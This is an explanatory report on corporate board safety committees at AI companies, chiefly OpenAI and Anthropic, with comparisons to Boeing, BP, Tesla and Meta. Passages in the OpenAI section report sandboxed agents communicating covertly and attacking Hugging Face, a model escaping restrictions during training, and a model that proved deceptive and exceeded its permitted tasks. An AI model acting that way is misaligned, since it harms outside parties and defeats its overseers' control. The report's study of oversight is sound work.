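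Delaying a product is less drastic than dismissing a popular leader. A six-week delay doesn't force employees to choose between their company and its chief executive, and it probably wouldn't wipe out the value of their shares. Independent directors might find it easier to hold firm over a delay if they know about the product in time. OpenAI's board had no advance notice when the company launched ChatGPT, its most important release, in November 2022. Toner and McCauley found out from screenshots on social media.

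## Can a safety committee stop an AI company from releasing a model?

A safety committee can stop a release if the company has given it enough power and it learns about the release in time. At OpenAI, the committee has that power on paper, and its chair has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay. Anthropic has a committee of two directors, but it is unclear whether they have any power over releases.

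### How a committee gets its power

Under section 141(c) of the Delaware Code, a committee's powers come from a board resolution or the bylaws. A board could let a safety committee make the final decision on product releases, and that decision would bind the company as if the whole board had made it. Only directors can sit on a committee with such powers, though employees and outside experts can advise it.

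The board can usually take back the powers it gives a safety committee. Suppose a board of seven has a safety committee of three, and all three vote against a release. The other four directors are a majority of the board, so they can vote to dissolve the committee and then approve the release themselves. They may not need to dissolve it if the resolution that created the committee left the full board free to decide on releases.

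A company can keep its board from taking away the safety committee's power to block a release by putting that power in a document the board cannot change alone. Bylaws offer little protection, because most charters let the board amend them. The charter is safer, since shareholders must also approve any change to it, although shareholders who want the release may well do so. A company can also sign a contract that requires the committee's consent for certain actions. This works best if the other party is an organization that the board doesn't control.

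### Four grades of power

A committee may have the power to advise, delay, approve or halt. The table ranks these from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the committee can do | What happens if the committee ties or never meets |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend that the board or management hold a model back | The release goes ahead |
| Delay | Postpone a release for a time or until the company meets a condition | The release goes ahead |
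| Approve | Refuse the consent that a release needs | The release does not go ahead |
| Halt | Stop a release, even of a model that has passed the company's own tests | The release goes ahead |

A power to halt ranks highest because the committee can use it against decisions that nobody submitted for review and, depending on its wording, against a model that customers already use. But the committee has to notice the danger, meet and find a majority before it can halt anything. An approval right blocks a launch without any of these steps, so it protects better against launches the committee knows little about, and a cautious company would grant both powers.

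In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its safety committee as able to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns, with no time limit. Whether the committee can use this power to stop a release depends on who decides that a concern is resolved. The committee can delay a model forever if it makes that decision, but if management does, the committee can do little more than give advice and make management wait.

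### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, so six of the nine original members worked for the company they were helping to oversee. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

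After the review, the board changed the committee's membership and powers. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee, and that its other members would be D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer on it. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major models, and the committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release. This wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board objected.

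The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had reviewed the plan and could have opposed it. They agreed not to object in return for a series of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains four that matter most here:

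- **Mission only.** On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or highly capable AI, benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- **Approval.** The SSC remains a committee of the non-profit, and a contract between the two organizations must give it "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security.
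- **Halting releases.** The committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- **A separate chair.** The committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but not on the for-profit company's. The chair may observe all meetings of the for-profit company's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors receive.

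The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching terms.

The mission-only rule removes the balancing that public benefit corporation (PBC) law ordinarily requires. OpenAI directors can argue for delaying a dangerous model without showing that the delay is good for business, and they cannot use lost revenue as a reason to release it. However, nobody can easily check what a director was privately considering.

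Kolter has no vote on the for-profit company's board, so he cannot break a tie there. But if a majority of his safety committee agrees, he can stop a release even when every manager and investor wants it. A tie-breaking vote would not give him that power.

The approval right may be weaker than it sounds. The agreement describes it as "consistent with current practice", and in 2024 OpenAI had mentioned only a power to delay. Kolter told the Associated Press that the terms largely confirmed authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The contract itself is not public, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". A tied committee vote blocks a model if the company needs the committee's consent before every major release, but not if the committee can only object.

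### Management makes the first decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks, management judges whether a model is safe enough before the committee does. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone designated to act instead, then decides whether to release the model. The committee can halt a release even if management has decided that the model meets the framework's thresholds.

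This order makes sense for a committee of part-time directors, who could hardly test every model themselves. But it means management sees the results first, prepares the briefing and proposes the release date. To stop the model, the committee has to contradict the chief executive's judgment, perhaps shortly before a planned launch, using mostly information from the chief executive's staff.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out in September that the company had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it didn't reflect the committee's place in the new structure or the power to halt releases that the attorneys general had secured. OpenAI had also promised to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities,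 the most dangerous level, before any model reached that level, but it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating for hacking ability before making the update.

The gap leaves the committee without a written standard for the models that most need one. Its members would have to decide case by case how much protection is enough, after a model is finished and before it is released. They would still have the committee's power, which rests on the agreements with the attorneys general.

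### Two formal delays

For more than a year after gaining the power to delay releases, the committee gave no public sign of having used it. Kolter declined to discuss the matter with O'Brien in November 2025 because the committee's proceedings were confidential. Around the same time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calling the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company.

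In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Not For Private Gain reports from the transcript. He said the committee's requests for more information before a final review had also led to delays on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back.

This testimony weakens Weissman's objection, but Kolter did not explain which models the committee had delayed, or when and why. The delays could have lasted three days or three months. He also spoke of requests rather than orders. The lack of resistance may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that hardly affected the company.

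The committee's requests for information are perhaps the better evidence of its power. They could have delayed a release only if management was waiting for the committee to finish its review. So the committee may have something close to an approval right in practice, at least for major models, whether or not the contract grants one.

### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in isolated environments called sandboxes. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and around 700 took part in the attack. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied private code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

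The committee could not use its power to halt releases here, because nobody had proposed a release. It also has authority to review safety practices during a model's development, which covers this kind of test, but it could have intervened only if somebody had told it what was happening.

There was time to act before the attack. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed agents in different sandboxes exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. On June 27, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to its hacking tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

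Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do this work, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. The Foundation has hired mainly for grant-making and general operations. Nathan Calvin, one of the five signatories of the coalition's September report, had been more hopeful a year earlier, when he told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) had also praised the approval right and the power to halt releases.

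Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the for-profit company must supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee does lack staff, that board probably hasn't insisted on them. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which suggests that he may not see a need for a separate team.

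Even with more staff, the committee would be too slow for some emergencies. On September 20, another OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Part-time directors can hardly meet and vote in that time, but they can decide in advance which alarms must stop a run and who must respond to them.

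On November 16, California sued both the for-profit company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. The state is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Because the Foundation is now a defendant, its directors have a legal reason to ask what their committee is being told.

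### A fifth member

On September 9, 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. It announced that he would also attend the for-profit company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a research organization in the same field and became an adviser at the US government's AI standards centre.

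In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. Someone who publishes such views on joining a committee seems unlikely to approve a model just to avoid a quarrel. Christiano also has the technical knowledge to question a briefing that other directors might have to take on trust.

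But he has only one vote. If the four earlier members are still serving, the committee now has five members and needs three votes to act. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published about a year after the agreements, found that Kolter and Christiano were the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. To halt a release, they would need at least one of the other three committee members to vote with them. If the release needed the committee's approval, the other three could approve it without Kolter's or Christiano's vote.

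The three directors must consider only the mission when they vote on safety, but they also help run a business that is preparing to sell shares to the public. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The full board could also restrict the committee. Six of its 11 directors could vote to replace the committee's members or change the resolution that gave it its powers, and nine directors serve on both boards. The committee's main protection is an agreement with California that OpenAI cannot end without the state's written consent. The Foundation must notify the state's attorney general, who could take OpenAI to court, before any material change to the committee's authority.

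### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model appears to have come from management. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

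Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. Neither Rai nor Mint mentions the committee, and there is no public evidence that it took part.

The committee may still have influenced the decision, either through its confidential discussions or because management expected it to refuse or delay the release. But the case could equally show that managers will sometimes stop a model without pressure from directors, especially two months after a public disaster.

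OpenAI's annual report on its mission could clear up some of this. The agreement with California requires the for-profit company to publish one at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain noted in September that none had appeared, and asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what resources it had and how it had learned about safety incidents. OpenAI appears not to have published the report by early December. The agreement only requires the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission, so it does not have to mention the committee.

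### A committee of two at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the committee had two members, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. They were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, whom Anthropic describes as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a former White House deputy chief of staff. Neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has useful experience for this committee because drug companies cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it.

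The committee's powers are unclear. The Reuters report names the members but does not describe the committee's charter, which would set out its powers. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

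When a safety committee has only two members, its power to stop a release depends heavily on whether it must approve the release or must vote to block it. Under Delaware's default rules, both members must attend for a valid vote, and a one-to-one vote defeats any motion.

| | If the committee must approve the release | If the committee must vote to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Both members want the release | It goes ahead | It goes ahead |
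| One wants it and one opposes it | It does not go ahead | It goes ahead |
| Both oppose it | It does not go ahead | The committee stops it |
| One member is absent | It has to wait | It goes ahead |

Suppose a safety committee has two members, who each recognise a dangerous model 60% of the time and judge independently. If releases need the committee's approval, one objection is enough to block a release, so the committee blocks 84% of dangerous models. If the committee must vote to stop a release, both members have to object, and it blocks only 36%. The approval rule also blocks more safe models. If each member wrongly objects to one safe model in ten, the committee blocks 19% of safe models under the approval rule, compared with 1% when it must vote to stop a release.

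With a third member, the two rules would give the same result as long as all three voted, because two votes would decide the matter under either rule. The committee would then block about 65% of dangerous models and 3% of safe ones. Adding a member would therefore make it easier to block a release when the committee has to vote to stop it, but harder when the committee has to approve it, because one objector could no longer block it alone. In practice, the rules probably differ by less than these figures suggest, because members who read the same briefing tend to miss the same dangers.

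If the committee can only advise, the decision stays with management or the full board. Anthropic lists seven directors, so the five who are not on the committee could outvote its two members, unless the charter or a contract protected the committee's powers.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump to create similar committees. According to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026), each company would set up an independent committee "within or alongside" its board to oversee the company's safety teams and its internal and external auditors. The companies also agreed to monitor what their models can do during training and after release, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats.

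As reported, the accord gives the committees people to supervise but no power to stop a model. Whether a committee sits "within" or "alongside" the board could matter a good deal, because section 141(c) lets a Delaware company's board delegate its powers to a committee of its own directors but not to a committee of outsiders. The outsiders' refusal would bind the company only if its charter or a contract said so.

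Control over auditors would still be valuable. OpenAI's committee seems to get most of its information from management, and an auditor who reported directly to the committee would give it another source. That auditor might have asked in June why OpenAI was continuing tests that its own staff had linked to suspicious activity.

The companies also agreed to consult one another regularly on common safety standards. According to Report, the accord's measures could eventually become law.

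### Should the law require a safety committee?

A company can dissolve a voluntary safety committee whenever it wants, unless someone outside the company can enforce its promise to keep one. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) therefore proposes that states change their company law to require an AI Safety Committee on the board of every AI start-up, made up of three independent directors who are experts in AI safety.

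Fan and Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that their unusual legal structures had not freed them from the ordinary conflicts of company boards. They point to the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, including the two leaders of its team on controlling very advanced AI, as a sign that non-profit control had not made safety a priority. They prefer a conventional board with a strong committee, like the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts. They accept that requiring one would cost young companies money they need for building models, but think the danger is serious enough to justify it.

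The committee Fan and Nguyen describe would mostly give advice. It would "review and recommend" a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and oversee how management followed the framework. They do not propose that it should approve releases, so a board majority could release a model despite the committee's warning.

The comparison with audit committees is also imperfect, because an audit committee can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, with help from a profession that has applied them for generations. There is no comparable agreement on how safe an AI model must be. Two experts could read the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model, and the board could follow whichever expert it preferred.

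The proposal might have more effect on the board itself. A company with two founders and two investors on its board would need to add three independent experts as directors to fill the committee, which would make a board of seven. The experts could settle disputes between the founders and the investors, but those two groups could still outvote them four to three whenever they agreed on a release.

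Some companies could avoid the requirement. State company law applies to companies incorporated in that state, so a start-up could incorporate in another unless most states acted together. A rule for start-ups would not cover Google or Meta, which build some of the most capable models. Exemptions could also weaken the requirement. Nasdaq, for example, does not require an independent nominating committee at a company where one holder controls the election of directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, according to KSL.

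Suitable members might also be hard to find. People who understand advanced AI well have often worked for the companies that build it, as Christiano did. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the NVCA could keep a public list of candidates on its website, but a trade body for venture investors is an odd choice for this because the candidates may have to oppose those investors.

The proposal's best feature is that it would put several people with relevant knowledge on boards that now often have none. A start-up's board could not abolish the committee after an unwelcome recommendation, because the law would require it to have one. To let the committee stop a model, a legislature would also have to require the committee's approval for the most dangerous releases and prevent the other directors from replacing members who refused.

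## What have board safety committees achieved in other industries?

Delaware law requires directors to make an honest effort to learn about the company's most serious dangers. It does not require a safety committee, but having one is a common way to show that effort. Aircraft, oil and mining companies have had such committees for years, and some of these companies still suffered disasters.

### The duty of oversight

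Lawyers trace the duty to *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware ruling about a health-care company that had to pay about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. According to a summary on Mondaq, directors must try in good faith to set up a reasonable system for getting reports to the board. They can be personally liable if they never set one up, or if they have one and knowingly ignore it.

Few directors fail this test, because a shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. Gross carelessness is not enough. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. A person injured by the company's product has no claim under this rule.

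In 2015, products from the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company recalled everything it had sold. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against the directors to proceed. The case changed expectations, since for two decades hardly anyone had expected a board to lose such a case. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) lists the alleged gaps in the board's oversight: it had no food safety committee and no schedule for receiving food safety reports, and its minutes did not mention repeated positive tests for listeria.

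Blue Bell argued that it had followed the regulations, written sanitation manuals and paid for outside audits. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that, for the court, none of this showed that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety. The company's narrow business also counted against the board. Willkie (2019) notes that Blue Bell made a single product in a heavily regulated industry, so food safety was its main compliance risk.

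In February 2026, the case became the first of its kind to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). An executive testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, but that the chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products (Kay, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). If that is accurate, it is a good argument for reports that go straight to directors, because the person who would normally have informed the board stopped the tests. When the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described the directors as very likely to win.

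### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the crashes. Before the crashes, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and no rule required managers to report safety problems to the board. The directors did not hold a call about the first crash until several weeks after it, and attendance was optional.

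The case settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and a list of reforms. The board had formed an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, and the settlement required Boeing to keep such a committee, made up of independent directors. Boeing also had to give at least three board seats to people with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create a safety organization that reported to both the chief engineer and the committee.

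Zurn (2026) described the results five years later in a second case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks. Its members had extensive relevant expertise. They received a register of safety risks, updates on a channel for employees to raise concerns, and reports on accidents and other incidents. Boeing aimed to tell the directors about a serious incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting.

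On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing because Boeing workers had removed them to repair faulty rivets and never put them back. Boeing's directors had already heard about similar problems in general terms.

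| What directors heard in 2022 and 2023 | What happened to this aircraft |
|---|---|
| Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, was delivering parts with defects that Boeing had to repair | Spirit's fuselage arrived with faulty rivets |
| Boeing had lost experienced workers in the pandemic and was struggling to replace them | Nobody on the job that day had experience of opening and closing door plugs |
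| Workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete, and two years of effort had brought no meaningful improvement | Workers kept no record of removing the bolts and closed the plug without a quality inspection |

A committee of directors could have asked whether the factory should slow down until its repairs and records improved, even though it could not have known that one particular plane lacked four bolts. Management had planned to build 38 of these aircraft a month by the end of 2022, then postponed the target to mid-2023. In April 2023, management told the board that supplier problems threatened the schedule but that the risk was "manageable".

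After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, capped production at 38 aircraft a month. Its audit then identified 97 alleged breaches of the rules at Boeing and Spirit. In their final report in June 2025, the investigators blamed a series of production errors that reflected "systemic nonconformance issues".

The committee met within a day of the accident, and some of its members were due to join an inspection of the factory that took place less than two weeks later. This response was much faster than the one in 2018. But the committee had existed for more than four years when the accident happened, and faulty certification had continued under its supervision.

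One accident can't show that the committee achieved nothing, since nobody knows how many defects it helped to catch. Zurn's description doesn't prove that the committee was effective either, because it comes from the shareholders' complaint and from board papers, which record what managers presented but much less about how hard the directors questioned them.

### What the duty leaves out

The committee's clearest success was in court. Shareholders sued again after the door plug accident, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The shareholders had listed 95 pages of warnings that the board received over three years. Zurn held that these were at most "yellow flags", because they described general risks that management was already working on. A red flag has to show the board that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and be closely related to the harm that follows.

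The court accepted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." This makes sense as a rule about liability, because otherwise directors could reduce their legal risk by asking for fewer reports. But the remark is rather worrying for safety, because a committee that receives hundreds of cautious updates may struggle to recognise the one that should stop production.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026) conclude that boards benefit from clear committee mandates and detailed records of how they followed up problems. Their law firm represents Boeing and its directors, but the advice fits the court's ruling. A board can meet its legal duty by setting up a serious reporting system and paying attention to it, even if the company's products remain unsafe.

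Other cases have had mixed results. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reports that several claims survived in the two years after *Marchand*, but that courts have dismissed a number of others since 2023. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a September 2025 ruling that let most claims proceed against former leaders of the drug company Teligent, who allegedly failed to oversee compliance with drug regulations. Some settlements have been large, including $190 million at Meta and $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora. But Shiman's *Oversizing Caremark* (2025) examined every Delaware *Caremark* case since 1996 and concluded that the doctrine's reputation exceeds its legal effect.

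Directors lose their protection if they deliberately let the company break the law. Zurn contrasted Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly dominated the board and knowingly ignored mine safety rules. Massey's board also had a safety committee, but an explosion at one of the company's mines killed 29 people in April 2010.

The distinction between breaking the law and taking a business risk matters for AI companies. Zurn cited an earlier ruling that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk. Mondaq argues that the lack of clear AI regulation leaves directors unsure whether they have done enough. That may be true, but the lack of regulation also makes a successful claim against them less likely. If no law forbids releasing a model with a dangerous ability, a court may well treat the release as a business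 decision, and the duty of oversight would then give a safety director little help in opposing it.

### BP and the wrong kind of safety report

The oil company BP had a board committee for safety, ethics and the environment well before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP had focused on personal safety, such as preventing falls, but had done too little about process safety, which means preventing explosions, fires and leaks. On the panel's recommendation, BP appointed an outside expert to assess progress at its US refineries and report to the board.

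On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. That record again measured personal safety, not the condition of the well.

BP's directors had an independent source of information about refineries, where the previous disaster had happened, but no equivalent for offshore drilling. BP appointed an outside expert on drilling in 2012, two years after the blowout. An expert appointed earlier could not have corrected the crew's misreading of a pressure test in the last hours before the blowout, but might have noticed beforehand that the crew had no standard procedure for running the test or interpreting its results.

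### Tesla and a chief executive who didn't ask

In August 2018, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking the company private and had secured the funding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him for misleading investors. Under a settlement that September, Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Musk stepped down as chairman for at least three years. Tesla had to add two independent directors and form a committee of independent directors to oversee his public statements. Any statement that could matter to investors needed advance approval.

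One of the new directors, Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, had publicly called Musk a close friend and owned about $1 billion of Tesla's shares. Neither the friendship nor the shareholding disqualifies a director under a stock exchange's independence test.

In February 2019, Musk wrote without approval that Tesla would make about 500,000 cars that year, and corrected the figure a few hours later. The SEC told a court that he had not sought approval for a single post about Tesla since the policy began. In April, the two sides agreed on a more precise list of topics that needed a lawyer's approval. The SEC later complained to Tesla about two more posts, including one from May 2020 in which Musk called the share price too high. Tesla replied that neither had needed approval. Musk tried to end the arrangement in court, but in April 2024 the Supreme Court declined to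 hear his case.

Tesla's approval right failed mainly because Musk could post from his phone without involving anyone who might have insisted on seeing the approval first. Releasing an aircraft or an AI model requires many employees, so a company could instruct them not to proceed without the committee's written consent. But the directors would still have to be willing to enforce the rule against the chief executive, and there is little sign that Tesla's were.

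### Do companies with these committees have fewer accidents?

Companies often form a safety committee because they have just had an accident, which makes simple comparisons between companies with and without committees misleading. Suppose ten oil companies each have nine serious accidents a year, and the number falls to six after they form committees. Ten safer companies each have four a year and never form a committee. Comparing the two groups makes committees look harmful, even though accidents fell by a third at the companies that formed them.

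Comparing the same companies before and after they set up a safety committee can produce the opposite error, making committees look more effective than they are. A company is most likely to set one up after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without one.

Banking offers a better test because the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required listed US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to create a committee with banks that already had one, and banks just above the $10 billion threshold with those just below it. Neither comparison showed that the committees reduced risk.

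Studies of how banks organise their risk management are more encouraging. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk managers. Those with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. Both results are correlations, and cautious banks may choose stronger risk managers. Still, taken with the Dodd–Frank study, they suggest that where a committee gets its information matters more than whether the committee exists.

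Evidence from mining also suggests that directors and investors respond to information when it is presented to them. The same Act made listed companies include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, although the regulator already published them online. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that safety citations and injuries then fell by more than a tenth, compared with mines whose owners did not have to report. Few governance studies use a comparison group and count injuries, as this one did, but it did not examine board committees.

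### What a useful committee needs

The best-supported requirement for a safety committee is a source of information that the chief executive does not control. Blue Bell's directors had no such source for food safety, and the one BP's directors had covered the wrong part of the business. Engineers who report directly to the committee can supply this information if managers cannot punish them for it. Boeing set up such a reporting line, but its board papers still recorded allegations of retaliation against staff who carried out inspections on the FAA's behalf.

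A committee also needs people to investigate what it hears. Since 2002, US law has given a listed company's audit committee the right to hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee has no such right unless its charter or a contract provides one, and OpenAI's has no publicly known staff of its own. With a budget, Boeing's committee could have sent its own inspectors to check whether new training was reducing certification errors, without waiting for management's next annual report.

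Safety directors probably need expertise, because a director who does not understand a test cannot tell whether its result is reassuring. Boeing's experience shows that expertise is not enough. Its committee had experts, frequent meetings and plenty of reports, but Zurn does not mention any power to approve production targets. The FAA could cap production and did so within three weeks of the accident.

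### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has agreed to follow the rulings of an outside body, the Oversight Board, on whether particular posts should stay up or come down. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, to which it initially committed $130 million. The Oversight Board is separate from Meta's board of directors, which has its own privacy committee.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations that did not. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, though those adopted "in part" may have changed very little. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, so they have an interest in presenting it as a success, although they call it "far from perfect".

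They recommend that AI companies create similar bodies, with funding the companies cannot withdraw. Members would serve fixed terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. The bodies would publish their reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to both their binding decisions and their advice. Few company committees meet these conditions. Directors usually lose arguments about safety in private, while an outside body that publishes its reasons can at least make the company explain why it went ahead.

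But the Oversight Board's binding power covers individual posts, not the design of Meta's products or most of its policies. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily, but it could not block them.

Meta's Oversight Board usually rules after a post has appeared, which is often good enough because Meta can still remove or restore the post. An AI company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an outside body would have to rule before the release. It would then need early access to confidential test results, which the Oversight Board does not need when it judges a post that anyone can read.

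## Can a director chosen by shareholders stay independent of them?

Shareholders cannot dictate how a director votes, so a director can defy even a shareholder who holds most of the shareholder votes. But that shareholder can then vote the director out if the rules for election and removal allow it, and in most American companies those rules favour the shareholder.

### The power to appoint and dismiss

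*Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) describes the problem of director independence at companies where one shareholder, or a small group, controls the vote. At the end of 2016, a single shareholder held more than half the votes at 220 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares.

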